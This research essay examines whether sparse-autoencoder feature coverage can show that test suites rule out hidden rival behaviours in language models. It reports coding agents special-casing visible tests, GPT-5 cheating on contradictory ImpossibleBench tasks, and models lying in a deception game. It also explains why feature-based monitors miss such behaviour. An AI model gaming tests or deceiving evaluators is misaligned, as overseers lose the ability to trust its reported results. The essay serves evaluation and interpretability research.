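Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Less is Enough*, used feature coverage to decide which examples to add to a training set. They trained a dictionary of 65,536 features on a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B. Another language model, GPT-4o mini, judged from each feature's ten top passages whether it was relevant to a given task. They then compared the training data with an "anchor" dataset, a larger collection that represents the task. Their measure is

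feature activation coverage = |relevant features active in the training data| / |relevant features active in the anchor data|

A feature is active in an example if its value at any token exceeds a threshold δ, which is zero by default. A relevant feature is missing if it is active in the anchor data but not in the training data. For each missing feature, a language model writes new examples based on the feature's description, and the researchers keep only those that activate the feature.

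One task was to detect toxic requests. The original data lacked 214 relevant features. The researchers added 200 new examples, trained a detector, and tested it on 2,853 real user queries, about 7% of them toxic. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when a detector finds most of the toxic queries with few false alarms. This score rose from 39.0% to 62.6%. The best of seven other methods for writing training data reached 58.8% with the same number of examples.

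Across datasets made by different methods, coverage predicted results well on all the tasks.

| Task | Correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting toxic requests | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Judging which of two answers people prefer | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Steering sycophancy | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Steering "survival instinct" | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| Following instructions | 0.72 | 0.88 |

These correlations probably rest on few data points, because the paper compares only eight methods of writing examples. One of the eight was designed to raise coverage and also gave the best results, which could account for much of the correlation.

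The reported coverage figures also seem to differ from the formula, and they match a calculation that counts only the features missing from the original data. For toxicity, the reported 81.78% is 175 out of 214. If coverage was calculated this way, the figure for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) can take only six values, because only five relevant features were missing.

The controlled experiments are better evidence. Li and colleagues fixed the number of new toxicity examples at 200 and varied the share of missing features the examples covered. Detectors improved as that share rose, so covering more features helped even without more data. In another comparison, examples written for missing relevant features gave a score of 62.6%, while examples for randomly chosen features gave 50.6%. Targeting clusters of raw hidden states gave only 45.6%, so the dictionary seems to contribute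 something that simpler regions of activation space do not.

The labels were good enough for this purpose. Two human annotators agreed that 84% to 86% of a sample of features were relevant to the tasks. When the researchers replaced 20% of the feature summaries with summaries of other features, the toxicity score fell to 58.9%, about the same as the best competing method. A developer can tolerate such errors because a few badly chosen examples do little harm. They are a more serious problem for someone trying to rule out a rival behaviour, since a mislabelled feature might be the one related to that behaviour.

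Coverage also depended heavily on the threshold. The new toxicity examples covered 82% of the missing features at a threshold of 0, 46% at 1 and 41% at 2. Li and colleagues warn that features from a single layer may not be enough to capture sophisticated reasoning, which can depend on mechanisms across many layers.

### Nearly full coverage of safety features

*Qwen-Scope* reports a similar experiment on safety training. The researchers used a judge model to pick out features relevant to safety, generated harmful and harmless requests from the features' descriptions, and kept those that activated the intended features. The new examples covered 99.74% of the target features. This figure is high partly because the researchers discarded examples that missed their target.

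They then trained Qwen3-8B on 4,000 real safety examples and 4,000 generated ones, and tested it on harmful and harmless prompts.

| Generated examples | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless prompts refused | Overall safety accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random safety subjects | 20.0% | 36.0% | 72.00% |
| Targeted at safety features | 24.0% | 20.5% | 77.75% |

Overall accuracy improved by almost six points, entirely because the model refused fewer harmless prompts. That is useful, since a model that refuses a third of harmless requests is not very helpful. But the aim was to extend refusals to rare kinds of harm, and with nearly complete feature coverage the model resisted slightly fewer attacks. *Qwen-Scope* cautions that feature coverage does not guarantee better behaviour.

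### Has anyone tested whether coverage reveals hidden behaviour?

The evidence so far supports using feature coverage to spot redundant questions, compare what benchmarks measure, and choose training examples. It is less convincing for ranking a model's abilities, given how many categories the method of Bohacek and colleagues flagged. None of these studies tested whether suites with higher feature coverage were more likely to expose a hidden behaviour in a model known to have one.

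The sycophancy and "survival instinct" tasks come closest. But Li and colleagues already knew which behaviour they wanted there, and had pairs of answers in which one showed the behaviour and the other did not. They used these pairs to push the model towards or away from the behaviour, and measured how much the model changed. A tester looking for a rival behaviour usually has no such pairs.

Success at spotting redundant questions may not carry over to finding faults, because a question that barely affects model rankings or coverage can still be the only one that reveals a fault. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, and a model cheats on only one of them. Dropping that question changes the model's score by at most about 0.1 percentage points, which will seldom alter a ranking of 26 models. If the question activates 99 common features and one that no other question activates, dropping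 it also barely changes the coverage curve.

A tester could avoid this mistake by looking at which features would be lost instead of the overall score. The rare feature would then stand out, provided the dictionary contains it and it is active at a token the tester records.

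## What must hold before feature coverage can rule out a rival behaviour?

Suppose a tester runs a coding assistant on 1,000 tasks. The suite activates every feature in the dictionary that seems related to cheating, and the assistant never appears to cheat. Before concluding that the assistant has no such rival behaviour, the tester must assume four things:

1. The dictionary contains features for the mechanism that would produce the cheating.
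2. The labels are right, so the tester has picked out those features and not others.
3. When the features are active, the model is using the mechanism, and not merely reading or writing about cheating.
4. Using the mechanism would change an output that the evaluator checks.

If the dictionary lacks the mechanism or the labels are wrong, the tester has covered something other than the intended mechanism. If a feature is active whenever the assistant reads the word "cheating", a test suite can cover it without giving the assistant any reason to cheat. The last assumption depends on how the evaluator scores the answers, so even a perfect dictionary can't guarantee it.

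### Running a faulty line and noticing the fault

Mutation testing, in which software testers plant faults called mutants in a program, has a similar chain of conditions. A test detects a mutant only if it runs the faulty line, the line produces a wrong value, the error carries through to the program's final state, and the test checks the part of that state that is wrong.

*Ripples of a Mutation* (Du, Palepu and Jones, 2024) gives the example of a subscription account with a balance of 10. Charging one month's fee reduces the balance to 0 and activates the membership. A later line should cancel the membership if the balance is below zero, but the mutant also cancels it at exactly zero. The test charges one month, then checks that the charge succeeded and that the balance is 0. It runs the faulty line, which wrongly cancels the membership, but still passes because it never checks the membership.

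The researchers followed more than 1.1 million test runs on 43,577 mutants in ten Java projects. Every run they analysed reached the mutant. Depending on the project, 64% to 94% of the runs had a wrong internal state just afterwards, and in 85% to 93% of those the error lasted until the program returned to the test. The tests missed many of these lasting errors, and only 22% to 67% of all analysed runs ended in a failed test.

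On average, between 8 and 104 tests reached each mutant, so a mutant usually had several chances to cause a failure. But extra tests don't help if they all fail to check the same thing. A hundred tests of the subscription account would miss the fault if none checked the membership.

Subtle faults were also harder to detect. Mutants that changed a comparison only at its boundary, such as from > to >=, produced a wrong internal state just afterwards in 29% of runs, compared with 80% for mutants that reversed a condition. A rival behaviour is probably more like the boundary fault, because by definition it has matched the intended behaviour on every result so far.

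Statement coverage measures only whether a test runs a line, but it measures that exactly. For feature coverage to measure even the equivalent for features, the assumptions about the dictionary, the labels and the use of the mechanism must hold. Even "weak" mutation testing requires more than coverage, because it counts a mutant as detected only if a test both runs the faulty line and produces a wrong internal state (*Property-Based Mutation Testing*, 2023).

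In the early 1990s, Voas and Miller's *Improving the Software Development Process Using Testability Research* treated testability as how likely tests are to reveal a fault if there is one. Some researchers had instead called a program "testable" if it was easy to write tests that covered it. By that earlier definition, a program with no branches or loops is highly testable, since every input runs every line, but tests can still be unlikely to reveal a fault in it.

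### Three ways to test a coding assistant

The two coding assistants from earlier have the same score, but one is honest and the other sometimes special-cases, meaning it writes code that just returns the expected answers to the visible tests. We assume for now that the dictionary is perfect and includes a feature for noticing visible tests. The table compares three suites built from the same tasks.

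| Test suite | Feature for visible tests | Honest solution | Special-cased solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| No visible tests, scored by hidden tests | silent | passes | never occurs |
| Visible tests, scored by the same tests | active | passes | passes |
| Visible tests, scored by held-out tests | active | passes | usually fails |

Without visible tests, the assistant has no expected answers to copy, so it has no opportunity to special-case its solution. Coverage is useful here because the tester can find this gap by noticing that the feature is inactive. When the tester adds visible tests, the feature becomes active, but a special-cased solution still gets full marks.

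Replacing the scoring tests with held-out ones exposes the cheating but doesn't change coverage. The assistant receives the same prompts and visible tests in both cases, so its activations are the same too, apart from any randomness in how it writes its answers. A tester therefore can't use any measure of internal coverage to tell which suite is better.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) tested real agents on coding benchmarks altered so that some tests contradicted the written specification. The researchers told the models to follow the specification, so any solution that passed must have cheated. GPT-5 passed 76% of the impossible tasks in one set based on real software repositories. When the researchers hid the tests from the models, successful cheating by the models they tried fell almost to zero. A tester who used only hidden tests could have concluded that these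 models hardly ever cheat.

Models don't always cheat when they can see the tests, though. On another set, of self-contained programming problems, GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of the impossible tasks. On a third set, changing the instructions reduced its cheating rate from 92% to 1%. The looser instructions asked for code that passed all the tests, while the strictest told the model to stop and report any flawed test. A feature for visible tests would presumably have been active under both sets of instructions, so a tester who used only the strictest ones could have reached full coverage and seen almost no cheating.

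Held-out tests can clearly distinguish rival behaviours. The memorised "compiler" that Zhao and colleagues found passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. The same search had earlier produced a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones, but it selected the memorised one for its higher visible score. More thorough visible tests are not a reliable substitute for held-out tests. When the researchers added visible tests that combined several functions, the gap between visible and held-out scores fell from 35 to 9 percentage points on a database task but grew by 25 points on the compiler task.

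Failing a held-out test does not prove cheating either, as *Countdown-Code* (2026) points out. In *EvilGenie*, the percentages for three coding agents on clearly specified problems work out to nine solutions that passed every visible test but failed a held-out one. Four of the nine were honest attempts, two were reward hacks, and three were heuristics that didn't solve the general problem.

An evaluator can also read the code. *The Verification Horizon* lists signs of special-casing, such as branches that depend on sample inputs, expected strings or the names of test data. Language models can do some of this reading. In the experiments by Zhong and colleagues, they caught 86% to 89% of cheating on the self-contained problems but only 42% to 65% on the tasks from real repositories. Like held-out tests, reading the code improves the check on the output, which coverage doesn't measure.

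### How much should a clean result count?

Let p be the probability, before testing, that the assistant has the rival behaviour. Let s be the probability that the suite would expose the behaviour if the assistant had it. If an honest assistant always passes, then after a clean result

P(rival | no failure seen) = p(1 − s) / (p(1 − s) + 1 − p)

If 100 of 1,000 assistants have the rival behaviour and the suite exposes 20 of them (s = 0.2), the other 80 pass along with the 900 honest ones. The probability that an assistant with a clean result has the rival behaviour is then 80/980, or 8.2%. If s is 0.9, only 10 of the 100 pass, and the probability is 10/910, or 1.1%.

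| Chance that the suite would expose the rival (s) | Starting from 10% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 8.2% | 44% |
| 0.5 | 5.3% | 33% |
| 0.9 | 1.1% | 9.1% |
| 0.99 | 0.1% | 1.0% |

Bertolino and Strigini (1996), in *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment*, derived an equivalent formula for ordinary software. They warn against confusing a test's "confidence level" with the probability that a program is correct. Suppose 200 of 10,000 programs have no faults, and each faulty program has a 5% chance of passing the tests. About 490 of the 9,800 faulty programs would pass, along with the 200 fault-free ones. Only about 29% of the programs that pass would therefore be fault-free, although someone might claim "95% confidence" that any one of them is.

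Coverage does not appear in the formula and matters only as evidence about s, which can be worthless evidence. If a suite scores special-cased solutions as correct, s is 0 for special-casing, so a 10% probability of that behaviour stays at 10% even with 100% coverage. Adding more tests does not help if none of them can expose the behaviour, so even a million tasks without visible tests would provide no evidence about special-casing.

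Suppose instead that the suite has activated all the relevant features, and the tester thinks each of the four assumptions is 80% likely to be true if the ones before it are. The probability that all four hold is then 0.8⁴, or about 41%. If the suite is certain to expose the rival when they all hold, and has a 20% chance of doing so otherwise, then its overall chance of exposing the rival, s, is about 0.53. A clean result reduces the probability of the rival from 10% to 5.0%, compared with 8.2% for a suite with a 20% chance throughout. This is a real improvement, but it is far from ruling the behaviour out.

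The difficulty is knowing s. Voas and Miller describe a way to estimate it for ordinary programs. They alter a line many times to see how often this changes the program's internal state, then change internal values directly to see how often the output changes. Their example estimates are 0.345 and 0.3. If both applied to the same line, a test that ran it would expose a fault there about 10% of the time.

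Bertolino and Strigini distrust this approach for complex software because planted faults may be unlike real ones. Many failures in large systems have subtle causes, such as two modules that make different assumptions about the data they exchange. Bertolino and Strigini also observe that nobody can measure the chance of exposing a program's remaining faults until someone has found them, by which time the answer no longer matters. The same applies to an unknown rival behaviour. Researchers can measure s on model organisms, models deliberately trained to misbehave, but must then argue that the real behaviour would be about as easy to expose.

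### When a feature never fires

Suppose a feature labelled "hard-coding an expected answer" never activates during the test suite. Perhaps no task gave the assistant a reason to hard-code an answer, or perhaps no test could make it do so. The coverage figure is the same in both cases, although the first is a fault in the suite and the second is good news about the model.

Programmers face this problem when a line never runs, because it may be unreachable, and when no test detects a mutant. Du and colleagues estimate that between 8% and 64% of undetected mutants, depending on the project, had no effect that the existing tests could have revealed, even with better checks. A programmer can often settle the question by reading the code and working out whether any input could run the line or expose the mutant, but nobody can yet read a large language model in this way.

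Some features represent an opportunity to misbehave, while others represent the act itself. "This task has visible tests" describes an opportunity, and a good suite should activate it in honest and dishonest assistants alike. "I am hard-coding the answer" describes an act. If that label is right and the feature is active only when the hard-coding mechanism is in use, an honest assistant will never activate it while doing its work, so requiring 100% coverage would fail the models that behave well.

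If a feature for an act does become active, the tester should treat that as a reason to inspect the answer, even if the answer passed every test, and not just mark the feature as covered. Bertolino and Strigini recommend something similar for ordinary software, where a tester who watches the internal state can catch an error before it causes a failure. Du and colleagues estimate that watching the internal state during the existing tests could have exposed, on average, about 52% of the undetected mutants.

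Du and colleagues found wrong internal states by comparing each faulty program with the original, but someone testing a coding assistant has no copy known to be honest. The tester must decide from a feature's label whether its activity is suspicious, so the result still depends on the dictionary, the labels, and whether the feature is active for innocent reasons.

### Which features should the percentage include?

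High total coverage can also hide gaps in the few features that matter. Suppose a dictionary has 65,536 features, of which 400 are relevant to coding, and 20 of those concern tests and hard-coding. A test suite activates every feature except ten of those 20. The same ten are also inactive in a large collection of ordinary coding data.

| Features included | Active in the suite | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
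| Whole dictionary | 65,526 of 65,536 | 99.98% |
| Relevant to coding | 390 of 400 | 97.5% |
| About tests and hard-coding | 10 of 20 | 50% |
| About tests and hard-coding, and active in ordinary coding data | 10 of 10 | 100% |

The whole-dictionary figure is almost useless here, since it would still be 99.97% if all 20 features were inactive. Narrowing the list to features for tests and hard-coding makes the gap obvious. But a narrow list depends more heavily on the labels, because one wrongly labelled feature changes the figure by five percentage points, and any relevant feature the tester fails to recognise is left out.

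The last row follows the method of Li and colleagues, who count only relevant features that are active in their anchor dataset. This makes sense for choosing training data because it removes features that the task may never need. It is dangerous in a search for rival behaviours because a mechanism for cheating may be inactive in ordinary data for the same reason that it is inactive in the test suite. The calculation then omits the ten missing features, and coverage rises from 50% to 100%.

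A tester could add known examples of cheating to the anchor data. This is possible for special-casing, because researchers have collected many examples, but not for a behaviour that nobody has seen. Publishing the list of silent features alongside any coverage percentage would at least let other people look for important omissions.

### Using the list to write new tests

The best use of such a list is to suggest tests that nobody has thought of. This requires much less trust in the features than ruling out a rival behaviour does. If a label is wrong, the tester wastes some time on an unnecessary test. If the dictionary lacks a mechanism, the tester may miss a test for it but hasn't concluded that the mechanism is absent. The result of a new test is still evidence even if the tester misunderstood the feature that suggested it.

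A tester could adapt the method that Li and colleagues used to write training data for missing features. They choose two of a language model's first attempts, one that activates the feature strongly and one that activates it weakly, and give the model both as examples for writing more. They then keep the new texts that activate the feature most. The contrast between the examples makes it clearer what the feature responds to than the description alone does.

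Selecting texts by how strongly they activate a feature could go wrong in tests of rival behaviours. The easiest way to activate a hard-coding feature may be to mention hard-coding in the prompt. That would raise coverage without giving the assistant a reason to hard-code, and might even reveal that someone is checking. A more useful test would be a difficult task with visible tests, or one whose tests contradict the specification, as in *ImpossibleBench*. The tester should record features both while the assistant reads the prompt and while it writes its answer, then check the answer with held-out tests. A task that offers a real opportunity to cheat is worth keeping even if it doesn't activate the feature that inspired it.

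## Which mechanisms can a feature dictionary miss?

Researchers learn a feature dictionary from samples of a model's activity, so unlike a program's list of statements, it can leave out some of what it is meant to cover. The coverage figure counts only features in the dictionary, so it doesn't fall when tests miss a mechanism that has no feature.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

A sparse autoencoder rebuilds each hidden state only approximately. The difference between the original and the rebuilt version is called the reconstruction error, and the features don't capture the information in that error. Suppose hidden states have three numbers and the autoencoder's dictionary has features only for the first two. The hidden states (3, 0, 2) and (3, 0, 0) then activate the same feature at the same strength. If the third number tracked whether anyone would check the code, nobody could detect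 that from the list of active features.

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied this error in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. A linear regression on the original hidden state explained between 15% and 72% of the error's variance, depending on the dictionary. They take this to mean that dictionaries mostly fail to learn some large subspaces.

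Larger dictionaries may not fix the part of the error that the regression couldn't predict. As dictionaries grew with the number of active features held fixed, this part stayed about the same size in the middle layers, while the predictable part shrank. Engels and colleagues suspect that the unpredictable part isn't made of ordinary features that a dictionary has yet to learn. Larger dictionaries also tended to do badly on the same tokens as smaller ones.

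Both parts of the error affect the model's output. Next-token predictions get worse when researchers replace hidden states with their reconstructions, and adding back either part of the error improves them roughly in proportion to that part's size. So the model depends on information that the features lack. The study didn't look for rival behaviours, and the error may not contain any. But a tester could report the size of the error on each test alongside the coverage figure, which is least trustworthy where the error is large.

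### Rare concepts

A dictionary has a limited number of features, and training favours those that most reduce the average error. Like PCA, a dictionary can therefore miss a property that is strong but rare. Engels and colleagues cite earlier work at Anthropic on groups of concepts such as cities, animals and chemical elements, which found that a concept's frequency predicted whether a dictionary learned it.

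The training text matters for the same reason. A property present on one token in 100 million appears about 80 times in 8 billion tokens. If those tokens come from ordinary web pages rather than transcripts of coding agents, a mechanism for special-casing visible tests might never be active.

Methods designed to handle rare features depend on assumptions about how rare those features are. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes a training method that gives different groups of features different target frequencies. In an artificial test with 128 known features, the method recovered 100% of them when the targets covered the true frequencies and 3.9% when they didn't. Nobody knows the true frequencies in a real language model, especially for behaviours that nobody has seen.

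### Absorption and splitting

A feature can also have a sensible label but be inactive in some of the cases the label describes. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a feature in a Gemma 2 2B dictionary that seems to mean "starts with S". It is active on most tokens that start with S, but not on "short". A separate feature for "short" is active there instead, and it also carries the first-letter information.

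The researchers checked this by switching off the "short" feature, which greatly weakened the model's preference for S as the first letter. After they removed the "starts with S" component from that feature's direction, switching the feature off had no significant effect. They call this feature absorption, because the specific feature has absorbed part of the general one.

Absorption follows from the penalty that keeps most features inactive. Suppose properties A and B have perpendicular directions of length 1, and B never occurs without A. To represent a token with both properties, two separate features would each need an activation of 1, for a total of 2. A single feature pointing halfway between the two directions rebuilds the hidden state just as well with an activation of √2, or about 1.41. Training therefore favours the combined feature, and the feature for A stays inactive whenever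 B is present.

Chanin and colleagues reproduced absorption in a toy dictionary with four known properties. The dictionary recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one property occurred only alongside another. They also found absorption in every language-model dictionary they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and found more of it in wider and sparser dictionaries.

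Rival behaviours may be prone to absorption. Lying about test results is a kind of lying, just as "short" is one of the words that start with S. A feature for reports of test results might therefore absorb lying about those results. A suite could then cover the general "lying" feature with a few short stories about liars, even if the assistant's false reports never activated it. The tester would be wrong to think that the coverage count, though correct, included those reports.

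Feature splitting is a milder problem, in which a wider dictionary has several narrow features in place of a smaller dictionary's single broad one. In one dictionary, Chanin and colleagues found separate features for words starting with a lowercase "l" and an uppercase "L". A tester can still recognise both, but splitting changes the number of units and therefore the coverage percentage.

### One suite, two dictionaries

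In this invented example, a tester uses two feature dictionaries, a narrow one with three features and a wide one with ten, to measure two test suites. The mixed suite has a Python task with visible tests, a date calculation and a medical request that the model should refuse. The coding suite has four tasks with visible tests, each in a different programming language.

| Subject | Narrow dictionary | Wide dictionary | Wide features active in mixed suite | Wide features active in coding suite |
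|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test files | 1 feature | 4 features, one per language | 1 | 4 |
| Dates | 1 feature | 3 features | 1 | 0 |
| Refusals | 1 feature | 2 features | 1 | 0 |
| Hard-coded answers | none | 1 feature | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 3 | 10 | 3 | 4 |

The mixed suite covers 100% of the narrow dictionary and 30% of the wide one, although the model and the tests are the same. The coding suite covers 33% and 40%, so the mixed suite looks much better with the narrow dictionary and slightly worse with the wide one. Neither suite leads the model to hard-code an answer, but this gap is visible only with the wide dictionary.

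Coverage percentages from different dictionaries therefore can't be compared, as Joshi and colleagues' results for two GPT-2 dictionaries also suggested. Even with a single dictionary, a subject counts for more if the dictionary happens to split it into more features.

### Different features from different random seeds

A sparse autoencoder's random starting weights affect which features it learns. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained dictionaries that differed only in the random seed, which sets those weights. They paired the features of two dictionaries and counted a pair as shared if the two features' encoder directions and decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

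Two dictionaries of about 32,000 features for Pythia 160M, a small model, shared 42% of their features. Two dictionaries of about 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Dictionaries trained for longer overlapped more, and wider ones overlapped less. Among nine dictionaries trained for Pythia, about 35% of the features in each had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Some of these unmatched features are easy to interpret. One activates on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its nearest match in a second dictionary has a cosine similarity of only 0.10. A tester using the second dictionary might never learn that a test suite had no such citations. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide activation space, but not a complete list of the features a model uses.

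*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to worry less about this. They trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 features on one layer of GPT-2 and found that a feature reappeared, on average, in about 75% of the other runs. That figure isn't directly comparable with the lower ones, because they matched only decoder directions and used a smaller dictionary and a different model.

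Most features reappeared in nearly every run or in almost none. Individually, the unstable features mattered little. Removing them barely affected the reconstruction or the model's predictions, even though the researchers removed four times as many of them as stable features to offset their lower frequency. Many seem to respond to superficial patterns, since the word "substring" appears in 39% of the automatic descriptions of unstable features, compared with 11% for stable ones.

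Unstable features also spanned similar subspaces in different runs. Two dictionaries may therefore describe the same region of activation space using different directions, so one may lack a match for a feature in the other without missing the mechanism altogether. An unmatched feature is still a poor unit of coverage, because another run would divide the region differently.

The small effect on predictions is less reassuring for someone looking for a rival behaviour, because it is an average over ordinary text. Removing a mechanism that is active on one token in a million would hardly change that average, even if it greatly changed the prediction on that token.

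### Features that miss texts like their own examples

People usually judge a feature by the passages that activate it, but those passages can't show what the feature misses. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, therefore had a language model read 15 passages that activate a feature and write ten similar ones. For a feature that responds to watermelons, the model might write about a watermelon-eating contest. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new passages that activate it.

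They applied this to a dictionary of about a million features for Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 features that scored highly for interpretability, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Those 82 are only about 6% of the features tested, though the paper describes them as "many" interpretable features with poor sensitivity. Most features did well. The new passages don't seem to be the cause of the failures. Human judges rated 79% of 62 passages that had failed to activate their feature as indistinguishable from real examples, compared with 83% of passages that had activated it.

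Average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew, from 0.92–0.94 with about 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with about a million. The same trend appeared in smaller dictionaries of seven different designs. A larger dictionary may include more of the rare concepts, but its features are less reliable on average.

These averages may be too favourable for rare mechanisms. Tian and colleagues left out features with fewer than 15 examples in 2 million tokens, and features that were often inactive on shortened versions of their own examples. This removed 51% of the features sampled from the 65,000-feature dictionaries and 79% of those sampled from the million-feature dictionaries.

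Low sensitivity need not affect a coverage count much, because a single activation is enough to cover a feature. If a feature has a sensitivity of only 0.2 and its misses are random, the probability that ten relevant tests all fail to activate it is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. With 30 tests, it is about 0.1%. But the misses caused by absorption aren't random, so even a thousand tests containing the word "short" wouldn't activate that "starts with S" feature.

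A feature may stay inactive even when the test suite includes its subject, because the subject appears in a form that the feature misses. This matters most for a feature meant to detect cheating, because a tester might take its inactivity as a sign that the model didn't cheat.

### When the right answers are known

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to compare a dictionary with. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) avoids this problem by generating artificial hidden states from 16,384 known features. The features overlap, because each hidden state has only 768 numbers. Some features tend to occur together, and others form hierarchies like "golden retriever", "dog" and "animal".

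The researchers trained dictionaries of 4,096 entries for 16,384 true features, because they assume that real models also have more features than any dictionary. A test suite could therefore reach 100% coverage by activating every entry, even though at least 12,288 true features had no entry of their own.

The entries a dictionary did have were also imperfect. The researchers matched each one to the closest true feature and calculated an F1 score, which is high only if the entry is active on most occurrences of the feature and on little else. The best type of dictionary reached about 0.88. Simple classifiers trained on the correct labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so the information needed to detect these features more accurately was available.

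Real models may well be harder for sparse autoencoders, because the artificial features are all single directions, which is what sparse autoencoders are designed to find. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call this a best-case scenario. But nobody knows whether the amount of overlap and hierarchy among the artificial features is realistic, so 0.88 isn't an estimate for any particular language model.

In the experiment, one type of dictionary, which picks its active entries one after another, rebuilt the hidden states best but matched the true features poorly. A tester who chose a dictionary by reconstruction error alone could therefore pick the wrong one.

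### Can benchmarks identify a better dictionary?

For real models, researchers compare dictionaries using indirect measures, many of them collected in the SAEBench benchmark. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) found serious problems with two of these measures. Both involve switching off the features most closely tied to a concept and checking the effect on simple classifiers. At one common setting, scores on both got worse as the dictionaries trained for longer, which would imply that an untrained dictionary is better than a trained one.

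Chanin also trained four similar dictionaries, each from three random seeds, to see which measures could tell them apart. Only seven of 34 measures did so clearly, and four of those concern reconstruction. On several others, a different dictionary scored best for each seed. The most reliable measure of feature quality tests how well a few features can classify text across 113 datasets, but even it separated similar dictionaries poorly.

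The audit didn't include the measure of absorption, so it doesn't undermine the absorption results. But it leaves a tester with little basis for choosing between similar dictionaries. Even a high score would be weak evidence that a dictionary contains a rare mechanism, because the benchmark's tasks mostly concern common subjects such as professions and languages.

### Ensembles and specialised dictionaries

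Combining several dictionaries is one way to fill the gaps. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from different seeds, removed near-duplicates, and built a new dictionary from those that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it reconstructed hidden states almost as well as an ordinary dictionary, and its features were more stable.

This makes a coverage figure easier to reproduce, but it discards the features that few runs find, which might include the one that matters. A tester looking for gaps would do better to keep the whole pool, though even that may never be complete. In Paulo and Belrose's experiments, the share of features found in only one dictionary fell slowly as they added seeds and seemed to level off above zero. Adding seeds also can't supply a concept missing from the training text that all the dictionaries share.

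Training a specialised dictionary on different text addresses that problem. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that choosing training samples for a particular subject and changing what the training objective emphasises can improve access to rare concepts. Someone testing a coding assistant could train a dictionary on transcripts of agents at work, including known cases of special-casing, but this would probably help only with familiar kinds of cheating.

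Researchers can also train one dictionary on two models to find what differs between them. A preliminary note from February 2025 on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread covers this approach. Comparing a model before and after a round of training could narrow the search to what the training changed, but a rival behaviour present in both versions wouldn't show up as a difference.

Some of the researchers who developed these methods no longer make a complete list their main goal. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) explained that Anthropic's team had moved away from trying to fully understand a model's mechanisms, which had proven difficult, and towards safety work that could bring benefits within 18 months. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

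Lindsey is more optimistic about tools that translate internal activity into text. Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on them, although the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence. One example is the natural language autoencoder, for which Anthropic trained Claude to put its own internal activity into words. Such a tool doesn't need a fixed dictionary, so it might describe something that no feature represents. But testers can't calculate coverage as a fraction without a fixed list of units, and a description of what was active during a test doesn't show what the suite has left out.

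## Do features labelled deception or reward hacking fire when a model deceives or cheats?

In 2024 Anthropic trained large feature dictionaries on its model Claude 3 Sonnet and found features that seemed to represent secrecy, manipulation and biding one's time. The passages that activated them most strongly were mostly ordinary human writing, such as film dialogue about waiting years for revenge. The researchers warned against concluding much from the existence of these features, because knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different. They thought it was more important to learn when the features are active.

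A feature labelled "deception" might track the act of deceiving, an opportunity to deceive, or just text about deception, such as a story about a con man. A coverage figure doesn't distinguish between these three.

### Deception features during a game of lying

In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) adapted a party game, in which hidden Fascists play against Liberals, so that lying would help the model win. The model receives an invented transcript that runs to the sixth round, in which it is the Fascist leader. The other players demand to know which side it is on, and telling the truth would probably lose it the game. A law forbids lying, but the incoming president can pardon anyone who breaks it. All 38 models lied at least once, but with only 2 to 30 trials per model, the results give little information about how often each one lies.

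The researchers then examined Gemma with a public set of automatically labelled dictionaries. Features labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts" were inactive in most of the lies. Only "secrecy in interactions" was reliably active. Turning deception-related features up or down in Llama 3.3 70B did not stop it from lying.

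DeLeeuw and colleagues call these findings preliminary, and the main text gives no firing rates, so "most" could mean 60% or 95%. There is little reason to expect a feature for misinformation in the news to be active in a party game. But the two general deception features should have been active if their labels were right, especially since the prompt discusses lying. The secrecy feature may have fired because the game involves secret roles, rather than because a player lied. The researchers don't report how active it was when a player told the truth.

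A test with 149 prompts that tempt a model to trade on inside information gave a more positive result. Features taken together, without their labels, separated the responses in which Llama 70B made the trade from those in which it refused. However, the labelled features that differed most were "quantity fields in structured data", "securities market regulation", "financial trading transactions" and "trade execution code patterns", which describe trading rather than wrongdoing. These features also came from an 8-billion-parameter model, while the responses came from the 70-billion-parameter one, so the features may show only what the texts were about.

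### Features that respond to a few words

A more thorough test of labels concerns reasoning features, but its method would also work for deception. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) started with features that are much more active on step-by-step reasoning than on ordinary web text. Researchers often use this kind of contrast to find features for a behaviour. But reasoning text also contains characteristic phrases, such as "wait" and "let's break down", and a feature might respond only to those.

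They took the 100 features with the largest contrast in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. For each feature, they found the words that activated it most, inserted a few of those words into ordinary text, and measured its activation again. Between 45% and 90% of the features became more active, depending on the combination.

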